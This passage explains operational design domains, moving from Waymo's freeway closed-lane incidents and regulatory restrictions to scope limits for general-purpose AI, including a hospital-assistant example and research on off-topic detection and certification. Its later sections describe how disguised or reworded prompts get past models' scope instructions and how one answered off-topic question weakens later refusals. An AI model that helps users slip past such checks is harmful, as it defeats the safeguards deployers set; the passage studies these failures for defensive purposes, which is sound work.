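The traffic break is harder to classify than a closed lane. The car very probably detected the patrol vehicles as vehicles, since it tried to drive around them, and Rivers reports that it briefly used the shoulder. It may not have recognised that their slow weaving was an instruction to stay behind. Without the ODD and the logs, nobody outside Waymo can say whether the list of conditions omitted traffic breaks, whether the software failed to recognise this one, or whether it recognised the break and chose the wrong response. Koopman and Fratrik's list for drafters includes drivers signalling their intentions by how they move, and a traffic break is an official signal of this kind.

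The recall about traffic officers followed a collision. A Waymo car had been obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car had recognised the officer, so it detected the condition but handled it badly. Its software apparently treated losing sight of the signal as the end of the instruction, although the officer was still there. The shuttle's monitor avoids a similar mistake by treating missing readings as "unknown".

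Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses also involved cars that detected a condition and handled it badly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights would start moving again before the lights went out or the stop arm folded back. According to Claims Journal, the agency opened a query in November 2026 into whether Waymo's software update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo deployed the update.

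In both the school-bus and the freeway cases, Waymo reported a software fix, and the same type of incident happened again. A software update therefore justifies widening the domain only if there is evidence that it works in the conditions that caused the failure.

### An open freeway with a closed lane

A construction zone makes a freeway less orderly by putting people on foot next to fast traffic, moving the lanes and bringing in slow or stationary machinery. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes the journalist Andrew J. Hawkins, who writes that the industry long assumed freeways would be "the easy part" because they have no jaywalkers and no unprotected left turns. That assumption is sensible under ordinary conditions, but an ODD that includes "freeways" on that basis also includes their construction zones unless the drafter rules them out.

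Suppose that the drafter does rule them out. A car at position *x*, in lane *ℓ*, at time *t* is then inside the domain only if

*x* ∈ *M* and *open*(*ℓ*, *t*) = 1,

where *M* is the set of mapped freeways and *open* is 1 for a lane that traffic may use and 0 for a closed one. A map settles the first condition before the trip starts. The second changes whenever a road crew moves a cone. A list of planned closures helps, but crews start early or late, and a crash can close a lane without any plan.

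The car has to perceive any closure that is not on a list. Rain is a simpler limit to enforce, because a gauge can measure it without a learned model. No comparable instrument exists for closed lanes, so the software uses learned models to recognise signs, cones and machinery in sensor data. The domain check then depends on the same perception whose failures it is meant to contain, which is an especially direct form of the independence problem of run-time monitors. Adding "exclude closed lanes" to the ODD would not have stopped a car that failed to see that the lane was closed.

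The layout of a closure makes this harder. Cones mark a lane as closed but don't physically block it. If they stand 40 m apart, each gap is about eight car lengths, and a car doing 105 km/h passes a cone every 1.4 seconds. Each gap on its own looks like ample room to change lanes, so a driver has to read the whole row as a line. When a car is avoiding another hazard, its software may rate the empty lane behind the cones as the safest place to go, which would fit Waymo's explanation of the events in May.

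Entering the closed lane in these failures could also be described as a driving error inside the domain, rather than an exit from it. A freeway with roadworks may be wholly inside Waymo's ODD, with the car expected to drive past the works in the open lanes. Waymo did not include its ODD in the June recall report, so the report doesn't settle which description is correct. The car has to recognise the closure in either case, but the distinction affects who has to act, since an exit calls for a fallback and a driving error calls for better driving.

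### The domain as a regulator's remedy

The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, and the company's robotaxis continued to operate on surface streets. In October 2023 it had entirely suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Because a permit describes a domain, a regulator can remove the part where the evidence is bad and leave the rest.

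The restriction covers far more than the closed freeway lanes that the car handles badly. A ban on driving in closed lanes alone is useless if the car can't recognise them. The regulator needs a broader restriction that covers every closed freeway lane and that someone can check without relying on the car's perception. A ban on all freeways meets both requirements, since the car can look up freeways on a map and a police officer can see a violation from the roadside. However, it also rules out driving on freeways where no lanes are closed, which is nearly all freeway driving. Waymo's interim remedy for floods worked in the same way, by restricting driving at risky times and places.

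A smaller *E* that barred the cars only from freeways with planned works might have been enough. But it would have relied on complete lists of works, and Waymo had already improved its tracking of planned closures as part of the June remedy. After a second series of entries, the DMV had good reason to choose a limit that did not depend on either the lists or the car.

To return, Waymo has to show that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The shuttle's safety case claims the same two abilities, detection and response, for a wet road. Neither Potter nor Paoletto reports a numerical standard for "reliably", and Potter notes that the DMV gave no timeline. A numerical standard would help both Waymo and the DMV. If the cars drove past 300 closures without entering one, their true entry rate could still be about 1 in 100,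 which is too high for a fleet of thousands. Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this evidence while the restriction is in force. It was still working on the remedy on 30 November, according to Rivers.

NHTSA had a different power in this sequence, because it received Waymo's recall reports and can question whether a remedy works, as it did over the school buses. The flood report shows that a company can answer a safety defect, at least for a time, by narrowing the domain without changing the vehicle. This is quick and can be effective, but enforcing the domain then becomes part of the remedy. If the company later widened the domain without a final remedy, the defect would return.

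### What Waymo's crash figures answer

Waymo maintains that its cars are much safer than human drivers. It reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo also points out that the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries, and Potter quotes it as calling them "largely isolated incidents". The company restricted its own freeway driving in April and May, and in November it paused in states where no regulator had told it to.

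These figures deserve weight because they cover a great deal of driving and are evidence of whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars has reduced injuries on the mix of roads where those cars have driven. Removing the cars from all roads because of the freeway incidents might well cause more injuries than it prevented.

They do not answer the DMV's question, which is about one kind of place. A good average can hide a bad result in a rare condition, as with the shuttle's detector in light rain and low sun. Suppose that 0.1% of the miles were near freeway closures and human drivers crashed equally often everywhere. Waymo's cars could then have twenty times the human rate of injury crashes near closures and still show an 82% reduction overall, if their rate elsewhere was 84% lower than the human rate. Nothing suggests that their true rate near closures is this high.

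The figures also end in June, before the autumn incidents, and include only about six months of passenger freeway rides. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Crash statistics also leave out cars that drive through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Eleven such entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering is harmless, because even if they were independent, they could not rule out a collision rate of nearly one in four entries.

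Whether the incidents were isolated, as Waymo describes them, depends on what they are compared with. The company provides more than half a million rides a week, so 11 entries in about six weeks is roughly one in 260,000 rides, but most of those rides never went near a closed freeway lane. The useful measure is the ratio of closures the cars entered to closures they drove past, compared with the same ratio for human drivers, who also sometimes drive into closed lanes. A lower ratio for Waymo would support restoring freeway service much more strongly than any overall crash rate could.

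## Writing a domain for a general-purpose AI system

The shuttle has one job, so its ODD only has to describe where and when it does that job. A single large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and generates more on request, can translate a menu, debug a program or explain a blood test. The company that trained it usually doesn't know what a customer will ask for next.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argues that general-purpose models still need an ODD. Most audits of AI systems look at general properties without considering where people will use the system. Khlaaf holds that this makes the risk of a general-purpose model "intractable", because the model has too many applications, each with its own risks.

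Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. They have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle, and aviation has not needed one. Khlaaf concludes that a developer who wants to use a model in several fields has to assess the risks separately for each intended use. This applies even when the same risk appears in several fields, because its causes and consequences differ. For example, a fact invented by a tool for novelists does little harm, but one invented by a tool for lawyers could ruin a case.

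Khlaaf also separates safety from doing what the designers intended, which AI developers often call alignment. Getting into the correct lane before a turn is an ordinary system requirement for an automated car. A safety requirement limits the harm the car may do on the way. For example, the car may not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². An assistant that follows its instructions perfectly can therefore still be unsafe, and evidence of good alignment does not replace a risk assessment.

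### Five categories and a hazard worksheet

Existing ODD taxonomies list roads and weather, so Khlaaf wrote a new one for AI in general.

| Category | What the assessor records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | People involved at any stage | End user, data subject, person who labels training data |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm or an attack arrives | Training data, source code, interface |
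| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more than others | Race, disability, language |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Data, computing power, money |

The assessor chooses one application, works through combinations of the other categories, and considers what could go wrong in each. The assessor records each hazard in a worksheet row, with a triggering event, the likely effects and a field for each category, then rates its severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The developer adds safeguards, the assessor rates the hazard again, and they repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains.

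One worked example in Khlaaf is a skin-cancer classifier whose training images do not properly represent all groups of patients. The trigger is using the classifier on a patient who is not white, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. Another example is the lasting mental harm that workers may suffer from labeling toxic text for training, which is unrelated to the model's performance.

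The method's lists contain 16 roles, six main kinds of vector, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes 16 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 12,768 combinations for each application. Following the method literally would mean assessing every combination, which would take one assessor about six months at five minutes each. Most people will probably use the lists as prompts instead, as design teams do with those in UL 4600.

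The frequency ratings are a more serious weakness. Khlaaf offers no way to estimate likelihood and calls this an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The B in 2B is therefore only a judgement until someone tests the classifier on enough patients with darker skin.

### Does the taxonomy describe a domain?

J3016 defines an ODD by operating conditions, so it should be possible to tell at any moment whether a system is inside its ODD.

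Assets fail this test because data and money are things an organisation can lose, not conditions under which a conversation takes place. Most vectors also fail. Only some roles pass. The end user is part of the operating conditions, but the people who labelled the training data finished their work before the system went into service. Applications pass in principle, although "human health" is broad enough to include both a program that reads scans and one that gives patients parking directions.

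Protected characteristics are the most awkward category. Skin tone is an operating condition for the cancer classifier because the classifier's accuracy depends on it, and software could estimate skin tone from the image. Race is a poor substitute. An ODD that admitted only lighter skin would describe the classifier accurately but deny some patients the service, an objection that doesn't arise when a shuttle's ODD excludes rain. The developer should enlarge the validity envelope by improving the training data instead of narrowing the domain.

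The taxonomy works better as a checklist of hazards than as an ODD. Khlaaf's main argument, that each use should be assessed separately, does not depend on these five categories, and Khlaaf presents them as a baseline for others to extend. But adding more branches may not be enough. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which applies the term to AI systems in general, argues that ODDs are too complex for tree-like structures and that a formal description has to capture how their elements relate. These relations matter a great deal for language models, because a model that copes with legal questions and with Polish may still fail on legal questions in Polish.

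### What companies and lawmakers already write down

Providers already write down limits on general-purpose systems, though they don't call them operational design domains. Some of these limits are *conditions of validity*, the circumstances in which there is evidence that the system works, such as "Tested in English and French." Others are *permissions*, which cover what people may do with the system, such as "Not for legal advice." Readers can't tell from that permission whether the system's legal advice would be any good.

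| Document | Who writes it | What it mostly contains |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and instructions for use (EU AI Act) | Provider of the system | Both |
| Model card or system card | Developer of the model or product | Conditions of validity, in part |
| Usage policy | Developer of the model or product | Permissions |
| Scope limits in an application | Developer of the application | Permissions, some of which software enforces |

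The *intended purpose* in the EU's AI Act comes closest to an ODD. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". It takes account of the provider's sales material as well as the instructions, so a provider can't easily advertise a broad tool and declare a narrow one in the manual. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines instructions for use as information for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) about the system's intended purpose and proper use. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the instructions to state conditions of validity, namely the level of accuracy found in testing and any known circumstances that could affect it.

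The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, delayed the Act's high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

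General-purpose systems fit this scheme badly because their providers may not intend any particular use. On 19 May 2026, the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the guidelines address systems whose limits do not clearly exclude high-risk uses, and gives general-purpose systems as an example. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), takes the view that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose, and may take on a provider's duties if the use is high-risk. Both points give providers a reason to write down which uses they exclude, and should also concern a hospital that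 buys a general-purpose tool and finds its own use for it.

Model cards and system cards report how a model or product performed in tests and its known limitations. The University of California, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to identify foreseeable uses and misuses, and to use such cards to report circumstances that could lead to harm. If a card gives a score on English exam questions, the reader still has to judge whether a worried patient's message is similar enough to those questions for the score to apply.

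Usage policies forbid some uses, such as writing malware. A model can perform well at a forbidden task and badly at a permitted one, so complying with the policy isn't evidence that the output is correct. The developer of an application can add limits by instructing the model to discuss only certain subjects, filtering its answers, or restricting the software it can operate. Driving ODDs also include limits on what is permitted, since SAE accepts limits based on revenue or risk management. A car maker can test a car above and below a speed limit, but a limit on "legal advice" is harder to test because people disagree about what the term covers.

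### A proposal for agents

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) follows the driving standard much more closely. It covers *agents*, in which a language model plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools or a robot. The ODD is a certified subset of all the states of the world that the agent could reach. Five dimensions describe it: physical layout, sensing, context such as the time of day, rules about authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. The first three come from existing ODD schemes.

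Inside the domain, a separate statement limits how freely the agent may act:

*E*(*ŵ*) = (*L*, Π, *H*)

Here *ŵ* is the estimated state of the world, *L* the level of autonomy, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and *H* the longest the agent may continue before a check. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00. A clinical procedure has closed Room 15, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit but still inside the domain, as long as the robot keeps to a speed limit.

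An assistant that only handles text has few conditions that can be checked as directly as light with a sensor or a room's closure with a schedule. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable measure of distance between meanings. A water film of 0.09 mm is close to a limit of 0.1 mm, so an engineer can add a safety margin. We have no such scale for how close "Can I drink before my scan?" is to "Can I take my tablets before my scan?", although only a few words differ and a mistake about the tablets could be far more dangerous.

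The limits on tools and time carry over to text assistants without this difficulty, because software can list the tools and track the time. Bensalem and colleagues sketch their design but did not build it. They note that replacing the language model requires re-estimating every failure probability.

### An ODD for a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant on its website that answers patients' questions about outpatient appointments. A language model writes the answers, using the hospital's leaflets and its booking system. With invented figures, the ODD might read:

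- **Default.** Any condition that no line includes is outside the domain.
- **Line 1, tasks.** Include questions about the time, place, preparation and cancellation of an appointment. Exclude questions about symptoms, medicines and test results.
- **Line 2, languages.** Include messages in English, Polish and Urdu.
- **Line 3, users.** Include signed-in patients aged 16 or over, and carers named on a patient's record.
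- **Line 4, documents.** Include answers based on leaflets whose version matches the hospital's register.
- **Line 5, tools.** Include reading that patient's appointments and sending a cancellation request to a clerk.
- **Line 6, length.** Include conversations of up to 20 messages from the user.
- **Line 7, escalation.** Include hours when the appointments desk can take over a conversation within five minutes.
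- **Line 8, model.** Include only the model version and instructions that the hospital last tested.

| Line | What software can check | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tasks | Nothing directly; a person or a model has to interpret the message | No |
| 2. Languages | The likely language of the text | Mostly, except for short or mixed messages |
| 3. Users | The account and date of birth | Yes for the account, no for the person typing |
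| 4. Documents | The version number | Yes for the version, no for whether the answer follows the leaflet |
| 5. Tools | Access rights | Yes |
| 6. Length | The number of messages | Yes |
| 7. Escalation | Staffing and waiting time at the desk | Yes |
| 8. Model | The version identifier | Yes, if the supplier keeps versions fixed |

Line 1 matters most and is the hardest to check. A patient might ask, "Should I stop my blood thinner before Tuesday's procedure?" That is a question about preparation, which line 1 includes, and about a medicine, which it excludes. If exclusions take priority, the assistant refuses a question that the leaflet may well answer. If inclusions take priority, it may give its own advice about a drug that can cause a stroke or a haemorrhage when someone gets it wrong. The hospital could repair the line like this:

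- **Line 1a.** Include a question about medicines only if the leaflet for the patient's own procedure answers it, and give the leaflet's wording unchanged.

Many other messages will be just as mixed. "Can I move my appointment to the 14th? The pain is getting worse" is a request to reschedule that also reports a symptom. To measure how unclear line 1 is, the hospital can ask two clerks to sort 500 old messages separately. If they agree on only 460, the wording doesn't settle the other 8%, and no software can be reliably right about those. Hildebrandt and colleagues had the same problem with road images.

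A limit can be easy to measure and still be poorly chosen. Software can reliably count 20 messages, but the limit means little unless the hospital has tested conversations of that length. The number of messages may also miss what makes long conversations risky. For example, a mother might mention early on that the appointment is for her son, then ask 15 messages later whether "I" can eat breakfast.

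Line 2 needs separate evidence for each language. If 2% of 3,000 test conversations are in Urdu, the hospital has 60 Urdu conversations. Finding no serious errors in those 60 shows only that the rate of serious errors in Urdu is below about 5%.

Khlaaf's worksheet can help an assessor find missing lines. Its protected characteristics include language, which might lead the assessor to ask how quickly the hospital translates its leaflets. Suppose the English leaflet on general anaesthetics changes, but the Urdu version, which the register still lists as current, allows patients to eat on the morning of an operation. A patient who followed it could inhale food under the anaesthetic and die. The assessor might rate this hazard 1D, catastrophic but remote. Line 4 doesn't prevent it, so the hospital could also require each translation to be as recent as the English original. That might reduce the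 rating to 1E, because the hazard would be less frequent but just as severe.

For escalation, the textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes fields ask for clarification or decline to answer instead of making a confident error. Line 7 ensures that someone is available to take over. But a patient may still write about chest pain at two in the morning, which is outside the domain, and the fallback has to work there too, as the shuttle's emergency stop does. A fixed message with the emergency number is safer than one the model writes.

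The ODD also affects how the law treats the assistant. Annex III of the European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses, including scoring exams, sorting CVs, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Answering questions about appointments doesn't resemble any of these. But if the hospital deleted "symptoms" from the exclusions in line 1 and let the assistant decide how urgently emergency patients need a doctor, the assistant would probably be a high-risk system.

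### When generality is the product

The hospital's ODD rules out most of what the underlying model can do. A general assistant with an ODD this narrow would lose what its customers pay for. Many people use such an assistant because it can help with tasks nobody anticipated, and a restrictive default puts all of those tasks outside the domain.

*Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in terms of the output's *degrees of freedom*, meaning how many values can vary independently for a given input. A spam filter returns one of two labels, while a language model can return almost any text, which makes it useful but also gives it many more ways to fail. The paper rejects rigid constraints that would turn a general system back into a narrow one. Even the hospital's limits rule out some useful tasks. A patient who wants a short letter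 to her employer about the appointment has to ask a clerk, although the model could write it in seconds.

The usual reply is that the domain belongs to the deployed application, not the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a general-purpose model from a system that contains one, such as ChatGPT, which combines a model with a content filter. A hospital can restrict its own system without restricting a programmer who uses the same model. J3016 similarly gives each feature of a car its own ODD. Patro and colleagues also want developers to set requirements for each application or domain.

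The reply is convincing for an application with a definite job. The model stays general, and people who know the patients, the leaflets and the clerks write the domain. Those people need information about the model, which the AI Act is meant to secure. Annex XII covers the technical documentation that model developers must give to companies building on their models, according to the list published by the EU's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024).

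Some hazards come from the model itself, however, and separate assessments can miss them. Suppose 500 hospitals each assess their own assistant, all built on the same model, and find the risk acceptable. If an update makes the model misread dates, all 500 may send patients to the wrong appointments on the same morning. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to look for such correlated failures, and for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers can look for that capability without knowing who will use the model or for what. So Khlaaf's claim that risk is intractable without a domain holds for a general model's overall safety, but not for every particular danger.

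The reply fails for an open-ended assistant, because the application is little more than the model and a chat window, and no hospital or other organisation defines the job. The ODD would have to include nearly any request. Level 5 driving also has no ODD restrictions, but SAE can still define its scope as the road conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. An open-ended assistant has no comparable standard, because there is no typically skilled person who answers questions about tax, chemistry and chest pain.

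Assessing each use separately doesn't solve this either. Assessing a thousand uses at one week each would take about 20 person-years, and strictly speaking, the work would have to be repeated for every new model. Meanwhile, users would find many more uses. If the law instead makes the user responsible, as DLA Piper interprets it to do for high-risk uses, the assessment falls to the person who knows least about the model.

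The developer of an open-ended assistant can still write a partial domain. Limits like those of Bensalem and colleagues apply to any subject. An agent might be allowed to read email but not send it, or to work for ten minutes before it has to ask to continue. Such limits reduce the damage a wrong answer can do, but don't make the answer more likely to be right. The developer can also publish conditions of validity for the uses it has tested, such as summarising English documents of up to 50 pages. It can label all other uses as untested, though for most open-ended assistants these would include most of what people ask.

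## Do run-time domain checks work for general-purpose AI?

A rain gauge works well as a domain monitor for the shuttle. Engineers knew about rain before they designed the vehicle, a simple instrument can measure it, and rain doesn't change in order to get past the gauge. More generally, a run-time domain check is useful to the extent that six conditions hold:

1. The developer can name the relevant attributes in advance.
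2. Something other than the learned model can measure them.
3. The boundary follows the model's competence, so errors really do become more likely outside it.
4. The check detects an exit before any harm happens.
5. The system has a safe fallback.
6. The conditions don't adapt to the check.

Real vehicles don't meet all of these conditions either. Waymo's cars need learned perception to recognise a closed lane, and the runway detector was right almost as often outside its stated domain as inside. General-purpose AI could therefore fail to meet some of the conditions and still be no worse off than a robotaxi.

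How many it misses depends on the kind of system people build. The hospital assistant answers questions about appointments under its eight-line ODD. An agent with tools might manage the appointments calendar, moving bookings and writing to patients. An open-ended assistant answers questions on any subject.

| Condition | Hospital assistant | Agent with tools | Open-ended assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
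| Attributes named in advance | Yes, because the job is narrow | Tools and accounts, but not every effect of using them | A few, such as permitted tools |
| Independent measurement | Accounts, versions and staffing, but not subject matter | Permissions, but not purpose | Hardly any |
| Boundary follows competence | Only where the hospital has tested it | Weakly, since permission isn't skill | Unknown for most requests |
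| Detection before harm | Yes, if software checks each reply before sending it | For single actions, but often not for a harmful series | Possible, but there is little to check |
| Safe fallback | A clerk, in working hours | Depends on the steps already taken | Refusal, with nobody to take over |
| Conditions don't adapt | Mostly, since few patients try to defeat the check | No, because the agent's own actions change them | No, because users rephrase refused requests |

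Language models have an advantage over cars only in timing. A car at 110 km/h keeps moving while its software computes a response, so a handover needs 460 m. A text assistant can hold a draft reply for two seconds while software checks it, and the delay does not harm patients.

### Detecting off-topic requests

An out-of-distribution detector helps little with a language model trained on much of the web, because almost any message resembles something in the training data. Researchers instead compare messages with examples of the permitted use, and call this *scope detection*.

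Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested two such detectors on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The first needs a copy of the model that has had further training on permitted texts. It scores a text *x* by how much more probable the text is under that copy than under the original:

*s*(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | adapted model) − log *p*(*x* | original model)

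A low score suggests that the text is off topic. The second detector, designed by Shaheen and Mendelson, records which internal features tend to follow one another from layer to layer when the model processes permitted texts. It then flags texts that produce unusual sequences of features.

The table gives the share of permitted texts that each detector wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the off-topic ones. The results are for the larger of the two models tested, which has 9 billion parameters.

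| Permitted texts, and what the detector had to exclude | Probability ratio | Internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; very different texts, such as film reviews | 0.3–1.7% | 5–34% |
| Requests about music, books and films; requests about weather and restaurants | 9% | 32% |
| 13 kinds of request to an assistant; other requests | 26% | 21% |
| 150 kinds of request; other requests | 64% | 48% |
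| News on one subject; news on three others | 70–79% | 31–59% |

The probability ratio separates texts almost perfectly when they look different, but poorly when they look alike. Line 1 of the hospital's ODD requires separating texts that look alike, because it allows questions about preparation and excludes questions about medicines. Suppose patients send 1,000 permitted messages a day and each false alarm takes a clerk three minutes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the clerks lose nine minutes a day. At 26%, they lose 13 hours, and most of the alarms would be false because excluded questions are rare, as exits from the ODD are on the road.

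Some of these errors occur because the boundary is ambiguous. When Shaheen and Mendelson allowed only business news, their detector accepted an article headed "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales", which the dataset labels as science and technology. Many readers would also call it business news. A better model can't remove these errors, because even the people who drew the boundary would disagree about how to classify such articles.

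Most companies use a simpler method and instruct the model to stay within its job. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models obey these instructions. They wrote instructions for 21 narrow assistants, including one for medical scheduling, and gave each assistant 50 permitted questions in English. They also asked 3,351 factual exam questions unrelated to any of the jobs. Then they had a language model rewrite each exam question to look relevant to the assistant's job while keeping the same answer.

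| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. Two of the tested models refused at least 95% of disguised questions, so an instruction can be a useful layer of protection in a strong model, though it provides very little protection in a weak one.

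The fall between the last two columns shows what happens when attackers adapt their inputs to the check. Naveed and colleagues list deliberate attacks alongside noise and drift as types of out-of-distribution data. Unlike noise, attacks can change in response to the detector, because a user whose request is blocked can keep rewording it until a version gets through.

Once an assistant has answered one off-topic question, it is also more likely to answer the next. Lei and colleagues tested an assistant for personnel questions, built on Llama-3.3, that refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions. After it had answered a single disguised one, it refused only 53% of the plain ones in the same conversation. An estimate that treats each message as independent would miss this effect. The hospital could start a fresh conversation after any doubtful message, but the patient would then have to repeat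 things.

Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each user's message, telling the model to go back to its instructions. This helped some models but made others worse. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of permitted questions. But with the same reminder, Google's Gemma 3 (27B) accepted 37% of permitted questions, down from 74%. A hospital that changes its model therefore has to measure both rates again.

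Even the best scores do not measure how well a check applies line 1. A maths exam question has little to do with an outpatient appointment, even when its wording is disguised. The question about stopping a blood thinner before a procedure is hard to place without any disguise, because it falls on both sides of line 1.

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, propose a method that would suit such cases. A small classifier handles the clear messages, and a specially trained language model handles only those the classifier is uncertain about. They tested the method partly on data from a working dialogue system. A hospital could use the same kind of classifier but send the uncertain messages to a clerk.

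### A mathematical bound on off-topic replies

A detector's test results apply only to the messages in the test. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) sought a guarantee that holds for every possible message, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

Their system combines two models. The main model *L* is large and capable. The guide model *G* is small and has learned only from texts inside the domain, so it gives off-topic text a very low probability. For a prompt *x*, the main model proposes a reply *y* that is *N* tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The system sends the reply only if

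log₂ [ *L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*) ] ≤ *kN*.

Here *L*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the main model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, *G*(*y*) is the probability that the guide would write *y* without seeing any prompt, and *k* sets how strict the test is. If the reply fails, the main model tries again, up to *T* attempts in total. If every attempt fails, the system abstains (declines to answer).

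The guarantee follows in two steps. A reply that passes the test satisfies *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*), and a reply that fails never reaches the user. In one attempt, the chance that the user receives *y* is therefore at most 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*). With up to *T* attempts, the whole system *M* satisfies

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*).

The prompt *x* doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so users who adapt by rewording their requests can't raise this particular bound.

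Suppose an off-topic reply is 20 tokens long, with *k* = 5 and one attempt. If the guide gives each token an average probability of 1/1,024, the bound on the reply's probability is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the guide gives each token 1/32 instead, the bound is 1, which is no limit. The guarantee therefore depends on the guide giving off-topic text a low probability.

Emde and colleagues tried this on medical questions. Their main model was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They trained the guide, which had 184 million parameters, on about 200,000 questions and answers about biomedical research. They used questions and answers on general subjects as off-topic text. They call a system certified at ε when the bound is at most ε for every off-topic reply in their sample.

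Stricter certificates made the system abstain more often. The main model alone correctly answered 73.4% of the questions in a standard medical test. When the researchers counted only the correct answers that the system would have let through, the score fell to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. At the stricter setting, the system withheld about a third of the model's correct answers.

A busy service would need a setting close to the stricter one. Emde and colleagues arrive at an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles ten requests a second and whose owner can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. At 10⁻⁵ the guarantee would still allow a given off-topic reply to appear about 3,000 times a year.

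The hospital most wants to know the chance of *any* off-topic reply, but the certificate only limits the probability of each reply separately. If there are 10¹² ways to phrase advice about blood thinners, and each has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 100, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the full sum in practice. Their once-a-year figure therefore applies, strictly, to one particular reply. ε also comes from a finite sample, so an off-topic reply outside the sample may have a higher bound.

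The guide also checks the reply without the question. In the researchers' example, "Once a year" is a sensible answer about tax reports but bad advice about showers, and a tax assistant's guide would accept it in both cases. At the hospital, "Yes, that's fine" could answer "Can I bring my sister?" or "Can I double my dose?" Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its reply, so that the guide can check it.

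### On topic and wrong

In the same medical test, the main model got 26.6% of the questions wrong. Every question was inside the domain, so no topic check could have caught those errors. Emde and colleagues expect that their guide often couldn't distinguish sentences that look similar but have opposite meanings, such as "You may eat before the scan" and "You may not eat before the scan".

A topic check therefore prevents only off-topic errors. Suppose 5% of messages to the hospital assistant are off topic, and without a check it would answer 2% of permitted questions and 6% of the others wrongly. In 10,000 messages, it would make 190 errors inside the domain and 30 outside it, so a perfect topic check would prevent 30 of the 220. The check could still be worth having, because a wrong answer about a medicine may do far more damage than a wrong room number. But a low rate of off-topic replies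 is not evidence that the assistant is accurate.

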